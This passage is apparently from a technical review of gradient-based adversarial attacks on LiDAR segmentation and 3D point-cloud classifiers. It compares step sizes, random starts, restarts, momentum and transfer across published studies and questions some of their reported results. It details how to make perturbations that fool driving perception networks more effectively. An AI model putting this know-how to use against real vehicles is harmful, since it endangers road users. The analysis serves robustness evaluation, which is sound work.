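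PGD and BIM use only the latest gradient in each step, while the momentum method also carries over earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues call the momentum method MI-FGM and describe PGD as "similar to MI-FGM except for random initialization", which would wrongly give PGD a momentum term.

Liu and colleagues describe an iterative attack without a clipping step. The small final norms suggest that their code took steps of ε/10 instead of the printed ε. If so, the omission is harmless, because ten such steps can't exceed the budget.

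### How far the steps can reach

Kurakin and colleagues fixed the step at 1 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255 and ran enough steps for an image to reach the edge of its budget. They used min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, slightly more than the ε needed. For ε = 8 this gives 10 steps, with a total length of 1.25ε.

A step of α = ε/T removes that reserve. From a clean start, T steps of this size add up to exactly ε, so clipping never changes a coordinate and an attacker could delete line 5. A coordinate reaches the full budget only if its gradient has the same sign in every step. Each step in the opposite direction reduces the final displacement by 2α. If a coordinate takes 30 steps one way and 10 the other, it moves a net 20 steps, which is half the budget, or 4.5 cm if the budget is 9 cm.

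Another drawback of the small step is that all 40 signs count equally toward the final position, even though the attacker computed the early gradients when the points were in different positions. Larger steps let a coordinate correct an early mistake. At α = ε/10, 20 steps in one direction move it from one face of its cube to the opposite face, regardless of the earlier steps.

LiDAR-SHIELD's segmentation attack uses α = ε/T with 40 steps, so the actual perturbation is smaller than the stated budget wherever the gradient changes sign between steps. Its gradient-free attack does more damage than its PGD at the same per-coordinate budget. The perturbations in Liu and colleagues' ten-step attacks also have small norms, which suggests that much of the budget went unused. An attacker could have used the rest by taking more steps.

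A random start makes the shortage worse, because a coordinate may begin near the wrong face and have to travel up to 2ε. For a gradient that always points towards the same face, the table shows how many coordinates can reach that face and how far towards it the average coordinate ends up.

| Step size | Steps | Total travel | Coordinates that reach the face | Average final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
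| ε/40 | 40 | 1.00ε | 50% | 0.75ε |
| ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε | 67% | 0.89ε |
| ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε | 88% | 0.98ε |
| ε/20 | 40 | 2.00ε | 100% | 1.00ε |
| ε/10 | 40 | 4.00ε | 100% | 1.00ε |

From a clean start, every row would give 100% and 1.00ε. If the loss were linear, PGD with a small step would therefore be weaker than BIM with the same step, and at α = ε/40 PGD would achieve only three quarters of the possible rise in loss.

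The second row matches the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1. LiDAR-SHIELD's attack on detectors uses the same number of steps and the same ratio of step size to budget, but with a per-point L2 limit. A step of ε/30 is sensible for 40 steps from a clean start, because the steps add up to a third more than the distance to the limit. After a random start, a third of the coordinates fall short of the limit even when the gradient never changes sign. The third row matches the attack that Mądry and colleagues used to train networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

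Mahima and colleagues say that the step size α generally lies between ε/T and ε. Their list of fixed settings gives 40 iterations for the PGD attack but no step size. With ε = 0.09 m, that range runs from 2.25 mm to 9 cm. In a network with 10 cm voxels, each 2.25 mm step would move about 7% of randomly placed points into a different cell. With steps this small, half the coordinates couldn't reach the better face after a random start. A single 9 cm step could move nearly every point into a different cell, so each gradient would be as outdated as FGSM's by the end of the step.

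Because their loss includes a distance term, the step size also affects how closely a coordinate settles where that term balances the segmentation gradient. If they balance at a displacement of 1 cm, steps of 2.25 mm keep the coordinate within a few millimetres of that position, whereas steps of 9 cm repeatedly overshoot it. The distance term also undoes the random start for points that don't affect the segmentation loss, such as those the network drops during sampling. Plain PGD leaves these points at their random positions, which adds noise to the scan without helping the attack. With the distance term, each step moves them a distance α back towards their measured positions.

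### One coordinate with and without a random start

Suppose the budget is 6 cm, the step is 2 cm and the attack takes six steps, enough to cross the whole cube. The loss for one coordinate has a dip at −1 cm and a small peak at +1 cm, and rises by 0.1 per centimetre between them. It falls at the same rate to the right of the peak, and climbs at that rate from the dip leftwards to −6 cm. The gradient at the clean position points right, towards the small peak, but the loss is highest at the left edge.

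| Step | Clean start | Random start at −3 cm | Random start at 4.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 cm | −3 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 1 | 2 cm | −5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 2 | 0 cm | −6 cm (clipped from −7) | 0.5 cm |
| 3 | 2 cm | −6 cm (clipped from −8) | 2.5 cm |
| 4 | 0 cm | −6 cm (clipped from −8) | 0.5 cm |
| 5 | 2 cm | −6 cm (clipped from −8) | 2.5 cm |
| 6 | 0 cm | −6 cm (clipped from −8) | 0.5 cm |
| Change in loss from the clean scan | 0 | +0.40 | +0.05 |

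From the clean start, BIM jumps back and forth over the small peak and ends where it began. A shorter step would let it settle on the peak, but that would raise the loss by only 0.1. The random start at −3 cm lies beyond the dip, where the gradient leads away from the small peak toward a higher loss. The start at 4.5 cm leads back to the small peak. For this coordinate, a random start helps only if it lands left of −1 cm, which is 42% of the range. Five independent random starts would have a 93% chance of including at least one that helps.

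Gradients can be especially misleading in point clouds because the gradient doesn't account for points changing cell or neighbours. A random start changes which cells the points occupy before the first gradient is computed. With a 5 cm budget and 10 cm voxels, it moves about 58% of randomly placed points into another cell. Some of the new arrangements may cause errors that the gradient at the clean scan could not predict. The noise may also cause some of the errors by itself, so a fair test of PGD would include the same random shifts without gradient steps.

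The benefit is smaller when the network averages the points in a voxel, because those points share one gradient. Zhang and colleagues argue that moving these points identically weakens attacks on LiDAR detectors. A random start gives the points different positions, but each gradient step pushes them all in the same direction until some reach their perturbation limit or leave the voxel.

### What restarts add

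PGD with restarts runs the attack several times from different random points and keeps the most damaging result. Restarts don't help BIM, because it produces the same result each time unless the network itself is random.

To examine how the loss behaves around images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, running it each time until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers, on both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attack. The perturbations, however, were quite different. The angles between them were close to 90 degrees, and the loss dipped along the straight line from one to another. Mądry and colleagues concluded that better maxima, if they exist, are hard to find with gradients, and conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better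 than PGD.

Restarts still lowered the measured accuracy of their robustly trained MNIST network, which was 98.8% on clean images.

| Steps | Runs per image | Forward and backward passes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The two results are compatible because a slightly higher loss can be enough to misclassify an image that is already close to being misclassified, and only one of the 20 runs has to succeed. Longer runs achieved more per extra pass. Going from 40 to 100 steps removed 1.4 percentage points with 60 more passes, while 20 runs removed 2.8 points with 760 more. Part of the gain from longer runs may come from the step size, because 40 steps of ε/30 are too few to cross the cube and 100 are enough.

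*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), another image study, states that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against networks trained for robustness. Its own attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation, so it draws each new start at half the size of the smallest one found so far. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that random starts also made image networks trained on one-step attacks considerably more robust, because they kept the networks from merely learning to recognise FGSM's predictable perturbations.

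This history is not evidence about LiDAR segmentation. An image classifier gives one label, so one lucky run can turn a failed attack into a successful one. A scan has about 313,000 coordinates, and every run draws a random start for each of them. If each coordinate had the loss curve from the example above and none affected any other, about 42% would start on the good side in every run. The random differences would nearly cancel out over the scan, and the best of 20 runs would have only about 0.4% more well-placed coordinates than an average run.

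Real coordinates affect each other, so the differences between runs could be larger. But the calculation suggests that whole-scan restarts are inefficient against a segmentation network. The attacker could instead combine runs, for instance by taking the perturbation of a parked car from one run and that of a distant building from another. This should work when the two regions have little influence on each other's labels, but not for neighbouring points, whose shifts may be harmful only in combination.

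The narrow spread of losses that Mądry and colleagues found across random starts may not carry over to LiDAR networks. Their networks took pixels at fixed positions, whereas a small shift in a point can abruptly change which features a LiDAR network combines. Mahima and colleagues don't list a number of restarts among their settings. If they ran PGD once per scan, averaging over 500 scans would largely even out lucky and unlucky starts, but it could still miss damage that trying several starts per scan would find. Running the attack from ten starts on a few dozen scans and reporting the spread in mIoU would show whether the choice of start matters.

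The unbounded version of the 2021 attack on indoor clouds adds random noise to the perturbation whenever its objective hasn't improved for ten steps. This resembles a restart and keeps most of the progress that a true restart would discard, but the search also stays closer to where it got stuck.

### Adjusting the step during the attack

The step size α is hard to choose in advance because large steps are better for exploring the cube and small steps are better for converging on a maximum of the loss. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) report in *WITCHcraft* that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to α, so they draw the step size at random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this outperformed ordinary PGD with no extra computation, providing some of the benefit of restarts.

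Auto-PGD (APGD), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced for images in 2020, adjusts the step size as the attack progresses. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the cube, and APGD reviews it at set intervals. If the loss has risen in fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the last check, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation found so far. It also halves the step size if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the previous check. Each update includes a little of the previous movement, and the attack returns the best perturbation it found instead of the last one.

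In the example with the small peak, APGD would escape even from the clean start. Its first step would move the coordinate 12 cm to the right, but clipping limits the move to 6 cm. The gradient there points left, and the next two updates move the coordinate to −1.5 cm and then to −6 cm, where the loss is highest. APGD escapes only because its first step is large enough to leave the region where the gradient points away from the highest loss.

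APGD doesn't require its input to be an image, so an attacker could apply it to an N × 3 array with the same per-coordinate clip. However, it adjusts a single step size according to the total loss, so when most points in a scan are already at their limits, the steps get shorter even if other points still have far to go. A large first step may also move nearly all points into different cells at once. Results on photographs can't show whether the later small steps make up for this in a voxel-based network, so that would need to be tested directly.

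### The cost of 40 backward passes

Mahima and colleagues use iterative attacks that take 40 forward and 40 backward passes per scan. They found it too slow to run all their attacks and budgets on the roughly 4,000 scans of the validation sequence, so they used 500, about 12%. Even on this subset, running PGD against one network at one budget takes 20,000 pairs of passes, five times as many as FGSM would need for the complete sequence.

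If a pair of passes takes 0.2 seconds, that is a little over an hour. PGD on all 4,000 scans would take about nine hours, or just over a week with 20 restarts. Testing several networks and budgets multiplies these times. LiDAR-SHIELD adds some overhead because the attacked network runs as a separate service, and the attack program has to send it a request for each gradient.

An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the label changes, and only inputs whose labels have not changed need restarts. A segmentation attack has no such stopping point because there are nearly always more labels to flip. The 2021 indoor attack stops when a measure such as the drop in accuracy reaches a satisfactory level. This saves time, but the result no longer shows how much damage the budget allows.

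Choosing a better step size and step count can reduce computation more than early stopping. After a random start, 20 steps of ε/10 travel 2ε in total, compared with 1.33ε for 40 steps of ε/30, and need half as many gradient computations. However, each step is three times as long, so the attacker relies on each gradient over a greater distance, which could matter for networks with small voxels. A short trial on a few scans would show which setting raises the loss more.

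This much computation is inconvenient when testing a network offline and close to prohibitive when attacking a moving car. A sensor that delivers ten scans per second leaves 100 milliseconds for each, so 40 pairs of forward and backward passes would have to take at most 2.5 milliseconds per pair. This is one reason Mahima and colleagues doubt that iterative attacks are viable in real time.

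## MI-FGSM: adding momentum to the iteration

BIM and PGD base each step on the latest gradient alone, so half of a point's steps in an attack can undo its earlier movement. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) addressed this for images with MI-FGSM, which keeps a running sum of the gradients from all iterations so far and moves each input along the sign of that sum. The idea comes from optimisation, where momentum speeds up gradient descent. Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM to win both the targeted and the non-targeted attack contests at the NIPS machine learning conference that year.

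### The update

Write $G^{(t)}$ for the N × 3 array of loss gradients at iteration t, and $m^{(t)}$ for the accumulated gradient, which starts at zero. Each iteration then computes

$$m^{(t+1)} = \mu\, m^{(t)} + \frac{G^{(t)}}{\lVert G^{(t)}\rVert_1}, \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m^{(t+1)}),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big).$$

The first equation divides the new gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its components) and adds the result to the previous running sum multiplied by the decay factor μ. The second is the BIM step and clip, but it uses the sign of the running sum instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The method is the same as BIM when μ is 0, and all past gradients count equally when μ is 1.

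Dong and colleagues' algorithm has no clipping step because it starts from the clean image with α = ε/T, though they mention clipping as an alternative. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) includes the clipping step, as do Mahima and colleagues for LiDAR scans.

Dong and colleagues added momentum to help the attack escape poor local maxima of the loss and to stabilize its direction, and they expected both effects to help against unseen networks. Mahima and colleagues describe the aim as reaching the global minimum by escaping global maxima, which is backwards. Their equations do increase the loss, so the error affects only the explanation.

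### Which points the norm covers

In a scan, the norm covers every coordinate of every point. A scan of 104,000 points has about 310,000 gradient components, and their absolute values add up to 1 after the division, so the average is around 3 millionths. The small size doesn't matter because the step uses only the sign.

Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm because gradient size varies between iterations. This variation is likely in segmentation with a cross-entropy loss, because each point's contribution grows as its label flips. Without the division, late gradients could outweigh early ones in the accumulated momentum. Dong and colleagues say any distance measure would work in place of the L1 norm.

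Normalising each point's gradient separately would produce a different attack. Suppose a point has gradient components along x of 5, −1, −1 and −1 millionths in four iterations, and none along y or z. With the whole-scan norm and μ = 1, the sum is +2 millionths and the point is still moving forward. With a separate norm for each point, the four values become 1, −1, −1 and −1, so the sum is −2 and the point has turned back. The whole-scan norm preserves the difference between strong and weak gradients, but it also makes each point's sum depend on gradients elsewhere in the scan. If the gradient on a parked car surges in one iteration, that iteration contributes less to the sum at every point outside the car.

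Momentum also affects points whose gradient drops to zero, for instance because the network's random sampling left them out. BIM leaves such a point where it is. In MI-FGSM, multiplying the old sum by μ shrinks it without changing its sign, so the point keeps moving by α per step until it reaches its limit or a new gradient outweighs the old sum.

### Oscillation and overshoot

Take one coordinate with a step size of 1 cm, μ = 1 and normalised gradients of +1, −0.6, +1 and −0.6. (Real values would be far smaller, but a common factor doesn't affect the signs.)

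| Step | Normalised gradient | Accumulated gradient | MI-FGSM position | BIM position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| 3 | +1 | 1.4 | 3 cm | 1 cm |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 4 cm | 0 cm |

Momentum moves the coordinate four steps forward, while BIM returns it to its starting point. A single loss curve can produce these gradients for both attacks if it slopes up at 0, 2 and 4 cm and down at 1 and 3 cm. If each slope holds for half a centimetre on either side, the loss at 4 cm is 0.8 higher than at the start, while BIM leaves the loss unchanged.

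BIM stalls because it uses only the gradient's sign, so a gradient of −0.6 moves the coordinate as far as one of +1, in the opposite direction. The running sum keeps the gradients' sizes and so recovers the overall upward trend, provided μ is large enough. At μ = 0.5, which is too small, the accumulated values are 1, −0.1, 0.95 and −0.125, and the coordinate moves back and forth exactly as in BIM.

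The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* likewise says that momentum prevents strongly oscillatory updates. Dong and colleagues found, on 1,000 images, that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with MI-FGSM than with BIM. They add that steadier directions make the final perturbation larger in the L2 norm. With α = ε/T, every reversal leaves part of the perturbation budget unused, so some of MI-FGSM's advantage over BIM may come from using more of that budget. Longer BIM steps with clipping could recover some of that advantage without momentum.

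Momentum can also carry a coordinate past a good position. Suppose the loss rises by 1 per centimetre up to a peak at 2.5 cm and then falls at the same rate. With 1 cm steps, BIM ends up alternating between 2 and 3 cm, where the loss is 2 above its starting value. With μ = 1, the accumulated gradient is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and then 0, so the coordinate continues to 5 cm, where the loss is back at its starting value. It then returns to 0 and repeats the cycle. With μ = 0.5, it stays near the peak, as in BIM. An attacker can keep the scan with the highest total loss instead of the last one, but coordinates overshoot at different times, so no single iteration is best for all of them.

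Clipping makes this worse because it limits the position but not the accumulated gradient. Suppose a coordinate has reached the right face of its cube after 20 equal gradients pointing right. If the gradient then reverses, perhaps because neighbouring points have changed cell, BIM moves the coordinate back immediately. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 needs 21 opposing gradients to do so, more than half the steps in a 40-step attack. With μ = 0.9 it needs six.

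Momentum also doesn't help much if an attack starts beside a small peak. In the earlier example with a low peak at +1 cm and a higher loss at the left edge of the cube, MI-FGSM with μ = 1 and 2 cm steps would move back and forth between 0 and 2 cm and never reach the left side. Momentum can carry a point over a dip that interrupts a longer climb, but it can't reveal a better climb in the opposite direction, which a random start sometimes can.

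### Choosing the decay factor

Older gradients have less weight than recent ones if μ is below 1, and more if it is above 1. At μ = 0.9, the first gradient of a 40-step attack has less than 2% of the weight of the last. At μ = 1.4, the first of ten gradients has about 21 times the weight of the tenth, so the attack increasingly resembles FGSM taken in small steps.

Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 on images and settled on 1, mainly because of its results on unseen networks. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) gives white-box figures, also on images, but for an unusual attack that changes an image heavily while trying to make the network keep the original label.

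| Decay factor μ | Success with the sign | Success without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 51% |

The version without the sign degrades far more when μ is too large. This fits the idea that the sign limits the damage from a badly weighted sum by fixing the length of each coordinate's step. But the table is a poor guide to the best μ for LiDAR because the goal is reversed. A LiDAR attacker moves points by centimetres and wants the labels to change. Mahima and colleagues don't report the μ they used.

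### Momentum without the sign

Zhang and colleagues brought momentum to point clouds in their 2019 work on object classifiers. They call their attack the momentum-enhanced pointwise gradient method (MPG). It uses the L2 norm, typically sets μ to 1 and leaves out the sign:

$$m^{(t+1)} = \mu\, m^{(t)} + \frac{G^{(t)}}{\lVert G^{(t)}\rVert_2}, \qquad P^{(t+1)} = P^{(t)} - \alpha\, m^{(t+1)}.$$

The update has a minus sign because G is now the gradient of the true class's score, which the attacker wants to lower. The printed norm covers the whole cloud, despite the word "pointwise". Naderi and Bajić describe MPG as iterative FGSM with momentum, which overlooks that MPG omits the sign function.

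Without the sign, nothing keeps the steps at a fixed length. If the gradient points the same way each time, the accumulated gradient has length 1, then 2, then 3, and the steps grow with it. After T steps the cloud has moved

$$\alpha(1+2+\dots+T) = \frac{\alpha\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Ten steps of MPG then cover 55α, compared with 10α for the same attack without momentum. Even if every gradient is at right angles to all earlier ones, the tenth step is 3.2 times as long as the first. Comparing the two attacks after ten steps each would therefore mostly show that larger perturbations do more damage.

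A fair comparison fixes the budget and lets the number of steps differ. Zhang and colleagues measured the budget as a one-directional Chamfer distance and set it to 0.03 when they compared the two methods. Step lengths still differ, because MPG covers much of the distance in a few long steps at the end, and each gradient must stay accurate over a longer step. Dong and colleagues avoid this in their L2 version by dividing the accumulated gradient by its length, so each step is exactly α long.

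Zhang and colleagues saw no significant difference between MPG and the version without momentum on the network that supplied the gradients. Their transfer tables apparently count only clouds that had already fooled that network, so the 0% accuracy listed there for both methods is not evidence that they are equally strong. In a separate test with the same budget, the attack without momentum left PointNet with 39% accuracy.

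### Momentum against PGD with full access

White-box tests on images can hardly distinguish MI-FGSM from BIM, because both almost always succeed. On four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, BIM succeeded on 98.6% to 100% of images and MI-FGSM on 98.5% to 100%, although Dong and colleagues state in their introduction that momentum raises success rates in white-box attacks too. Segmentation leaves more room for improvement because each scan has many labels.

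Mahima and colleagues ran PGD and MI-FGSM for 40 iterations each on their six LiDAR networks. The table gives robustness scores, where a lower score means more damage. The averages cover the five budgets from 0.01 to 0.09.

| Network | PGD, average | MI-FGSM, average | PGD, ε = 0.09 | MI-FGSM, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.717 | 0.681 | 0.600 | 0.559 |
| PointNet++ | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.477 | 0.580 |
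| MinkUNet | 0.633 | 0.726 | 0.398 | 0.474 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.292 | 0.388 |
| PolarNet | 0.671 | 0.755 | 0.454 | 0.511 |
| SPVCNN | 0.689 | 0.749 | 0.440 | 0.481 |

MI-FGSM slightly beat PGD on PointNet at every budget. On PointNet++, it was ahead at the three middle budgets and behind at the smallest and largest. On the four networks that sort points into cells, PGD did more damage in 18 of 20 comparisons, and both exceptions were at the smallest budget. On PolarNet, MI-FGSM's average was slightly worse than the weakened one-step FGSM's average of 0.749. An attack that uses 40 gradients should not lose to one that uses a single gradient, so the settings for MI-FGSM may have been poor.

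The comparison also varies both the starting point and the use of momentum. PGD has a random start, which may do some damage by itself, while MI-FGSM in its standard form starts from the measured scan. Mahima and colleagues didn't run BIM, which would have separated the effect of the random start from that of momentum. *LiDAR-SHIELD* doesn't separate them either, because its segmentation attacks are PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack.

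Tests on single objects do separate the two effects. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *The art of defense*, ran targeted attacks on ModelNet40 classifiers, and one of them, Yinpeng Dong, was the lead author of the original momentum paper. Their success rates on undefended networks were:

| Network | BIM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.87% | 98.78% | 85.29% |
| PointNet++ | 92.63% | 93.40% | 12.48% |
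| DGCNN | 78.65% | 78.00% | 23.34% |

BIM and PGD are within 0.8 percentage points of each other on every network, so the random start made almost no difference here, and the large drops come from momentum or how the researchers set it up. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, so overshooting may hurt it more than it hurts the untargeted attacks on LiDAR scans.

Outdated gradients may explain both sets of results. PointNet, where momentum did best, has no cells or neighbour lists. PointNet++ and DGCNN regroup points as they move, and the voxel-based networks reassign them to cells, so old gradients were computed for groupings that no longer exist. MI-FGSM keeps those gradients in its running sum, whereas BIM and PGD use each gradient for only one step. This explanation is only a guess, since neither study tested it, and the PointNet++ results fit it much better on single objects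 than on LiDAR scans. A direct test would run MI-FGSM on the same scans from the same clean start with μ set to 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. If the explanation is right, the voxel-based networks should lose the most accuracy at μ = 0, and PointNet should show little difference.

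## Transfer to other networks and the effect of momentum

Momentum mostly weakened the white-box attacks on LiDAR networks, but Dong and colleagues also wanted it to help against networks whose gradients the attacker can't see. They reported in 2017 that it did so for image classifiers, and two years later Zhang and colleagues reported a very large effect for point clouds of single objects. For LiDAR segmentation, Mahima and colleagues tested transfer only with PGD, so their results can't show whether momentum helps. In their tests, several networks surprisingly lost more accuracy to perturbations made on another network than to those made with their own gradients.

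### How to measure transfer

To measure transfer, a researcher computes a perturbation with the gradients of one network (the surrogate), saves the altered scan and runs another network (the target) on it. Repeating this for every pair of networks gives a matrix. Its diagonal holds the white-box results, and the other entries show what an attacker could achieve without the target's gradients. The researcher should save the altered scans in metres, so that each target applies its own rescaling and sorts the points into its own cells.

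For segmentation, each entry can be the target's robustness score. For classifiers, *Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) counts only the clouds that the target classified correctly before the attack and reports the share it misclassifies afterwards. Otherwise, a classifier with 90% accuracy would appear to be fooled by 10% of the clouds even without an attack.

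Two attacks can be compared fairly only if they move the points equally far, since larger shifts are likely to disturb any network. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal shifts. In the 2022 tests, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.18 barely changed how well the kNN attack transferred. This attack penalises points that stray from their neighbours, so it may have used little of the larger budget. Random shifts of the same size are another useful control, because if they hurt the target just as much, the surrogate's gradients contributed nothing.

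### Why a steadier direction might transfer

A perturbation fitted too closely to one network may fail on another, just as a network that has memorised its training examples does badly on new ones. Dong and colleagues drew this comparison for images. Momentum is supposed to reduce the overfitting by averaging over many gradients.

Split the surrogate's gradient at iteration t into a part s that the target shares and a part n that is peculiar to the surrogate:

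$$G^{(t)} = s + n^{(t)}.$$

If the shared part s stays the same and μ is 1, the accumulated gradient after T iterations, ignoring normalisation, is Ts plus the sum of the unshared parts. If those parts point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only as √T. Over 40 iterations, the shared part therefore grows about 6 times as much as the rest.

Suppose that, over four steps, the surrogate's gradient for one coordinate is the sum of a part shared with the target network, which is always +1, and a part peculiar to the surrogate, which is −2, +3, −3 and then +2. The surrogate's gradients are then −1, +4, −2 and +3, so BIM steps back, forward, back and forward and ends where it began. The accumulated gradients are −1, +3, +1 and +4, so MI-FGSM steps back once and forward three times. It ends two steps forward, in the direction that also raises the target's loss.

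However, momentum averages gradients over positions along one attack path, not over networks, so it can only remove peculiarities that change as the points move. If the peculiar part is −2 at every step, each gradient is −1 and both attacks always move the wrong way.

Networks that regroup their points may have many such quirks, because the surrogate's gradient can change abruptly when points enter other cells, and a target with different cells won't share those changes. Averaging over them could make an attack weaker on the surrogate but better at transferring, so MI-FGSM could still improve transfer despite its poor white-box results on voxel-based networks.

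The argument would fail if attacks with μ = 0 and μ = 1 transferred equally well when they started from the same scans and moved the points equally far. A more direct test would also compute the target network's gradient and measure its angle to the accumulated gradient and to the surrogate's latest gradient. If the accumulated gradient is no closer to the target's, any gain in transfer must have another cause, such as a larger perturbation.

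### Plain and momentum gradients on single objects

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, each trained with its official code to classify ModelNet40 objects. They compared the momentum attack, MPG, with a version without momentum. Both attacks were untargeted and had a Chamfer budget of 0.03. The table gives the target network's accuracy on the same clouds before and after the attack.

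| Surrogate → target | Plain, before | Plain, after | Momentum, before | Momentum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet → PointNet++ | 94.6% | 94.2% | 80.3% | 5.5% |
| PointNet → DGCNN | 88.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 4.8% |
| PointNet++ → PointNet | 89.8% | 83.0% | 91.4% | 2.3% |
| PointNet++ → DGCNN | 84.4% | 81.6% | 93.7% | 2.8% |
| DGCNN → PointNet | 92.6% | 87.5% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| DGCNN → PointNet++ | 95.9% | 94.6% | 71.2% | 19.7% |

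The plain attack lowered the targets' accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, and the momentum attack by 77. Zhang and colleagues concluded that plain gradients are ineffective against unseen point cloud networks and that momentum makes the perturbations transfer.

The two attacks may not have moved the points equally far. The budget of 0.03 is only an upper limit, and the results don't include the actual distances. MPG's steps grow as the gradient accumulates. If both attacks stop as soon as the surrogate's prediction changes, the plain attack stops just past the decision boundary, while a long momentum step may move the points much further. MPG would then produce larger perturbations under the same budget, and some of its advantage would come from their size.

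The two halves of the table also come from different sets of clouds. With PointNet as the surrogate, PointNet++ classified 94.6% of the unaltered clouds correctly in one test and 80.3% in the other. The exact percentages in the momentum test fit sets of 604 clouds for PointNet as surrogate, 879 for PointNet++ and 198 for DGCNN, or multiples of these numbers. The plain results on DGCNN fit a set of 385. The sets apparently contain only clouds that had already fooled the surrogate, so the clouds used to test each attack depended on where that attack had succeeded. Clouds that the target often misclassifies even when unaltered may also be easier to attack.

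Different examples alone are unlikely to explain the gap between a 3-point effect and a 77-point one. Larger perturbations might, and rerunning the experiment on the same clouds with matched displacements would show how much of the effect remains.

The same study also tested transfer between a point network and an image network on handwritten digits. It turned each pixel into a point, using the pixel's position for x and y and its brightness for z. A plain attack on PointNet cut that network's accuracy to 21%, and the same perturbations, converted back into images, lowered the image network's accuracy from 99.1% to 60.8%. Attacks on the image network barely transferred to PointNet, whose accuracy fell no lower than 98.9%, even when the image network got every digit wrong.

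The conversion may explain this asymmetry. An attack on PointNet can move a point sideways into another pixel, which leaves a hole in the image and mixes two brightness values elsewhere. An attack on the image network changes only brightness, so it moves points in the cloud only along z. Zhang and colleagues note that the converted images no longer look like natural digits. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from general damage to the grid rather than a weakness the two networks share.

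### Methods designed for 3D transfer

Later methods are designed to keep a perturbation from relying on exact details of the surrogate or the cloud. AdvPC requires the perturbation to work both on the altered cloud and on a version that an autoencoder has compressed and rebuilt. AOF concentrates on the cloud's low-frequency part, which is its broad shape rather than fine detail. The scale-and-shear method randomly stretches or slants the cloud before computing each gradient, so the perturbation has to work on many distorted versions.

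Random distortion helps some attacks transfer much more than others. In the 2022 tests by Zhang and colleagues, scaling and shearing raised the kNN attack's transfer from PointNet to PointNet++ from 11.0% to 26.3%, but AOF's only from 56.8% to 58.6%. The scaling factors ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which suits objects of no fixed size. In a driving scan, however, the same factors could move a car from 20 m away to anywhere between 10 and 30 m and change its height by up to half. An attacker would need a much narrower range for a LiDAR network that has learned real sizes.

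*Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Liu and Hu, 2021) presents ITA, an attack that moves each point only along the normal, the direction at right angles to the local surface, by at most 0.02 in a cloud scaled to a unit ball. A small network learns distortions that make the attack fail, and the attacker then looks for a perturbation that still works under them. When transferred from PointNet to PointNet++, ITA succeeded on 14.6% of clouds without distortions, 31.3% with random distortions of the whole cloud, 38.4% with random distortions of individual points and 54.6% with learned distortions.

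The distortions improved transfer more than ITA's choice of direction did. When Liu and Hu combined them with FGSM, its transfer from PointNet to PointNet++ rose from 4.0% to 38.3%, compared with 14.6% for ITA without distortions. Moving points along the normal also suits LiDAR poorly, because on a flat road the points move straight up or down, nearly at right angles to the beams that measured distant ground.

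*Generating Transferable Traffic Object Adversarial 3D Point Clouds via Momentum-based Decompose Perturbation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines MI-FGSM with an existing method that randomly splits a perturbation into two parts, each of which should be harmful by itself. The resulting attack, MBDP, uses a decay factor of 0.9. On ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.18, its average success rate on unseen networks was 54.7%. The paper's summary table compares this with three attacks that score at most 12.4%, but omits AdvPC, which averages 30.8% when calculated from the paper's detailed results.

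The MBDP tests are closer to driving than the earlier ones because Liu and colleagues also used cars, vans, trucks, trams, cyclists and pedestrians cut out of KITTI scans. Transfer averaged 75.5% on 240 of these objects. But each network still gave a single label to an isolated object and didn't have to separate it from the road or from other objects.

The study's results don't isolate the effect of momentum, because its tables include neither MBDP with μ = 0 nor the method it builds on. Read literally, the printed algorithm is MI-FGSM with a doubled step, because it starts both parts at zero and adds them together, so they receive the same gradient and stay identical. However, the random split also appears in the loss, and the code may work differently. Raising the budget from 0.18 to 0.45 increased the average transfer on the KITTI objects by only 0.4 percentage points, so something other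 than the budget probably limited the attack.

The table compares the methods on three pairs of networks. For the 2019 attacks, the figures are the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. The AdvPC and AOF figures come from the scale-and-shear study. The PointNet++ in the MBDP row is the version with one grouping radius per level.

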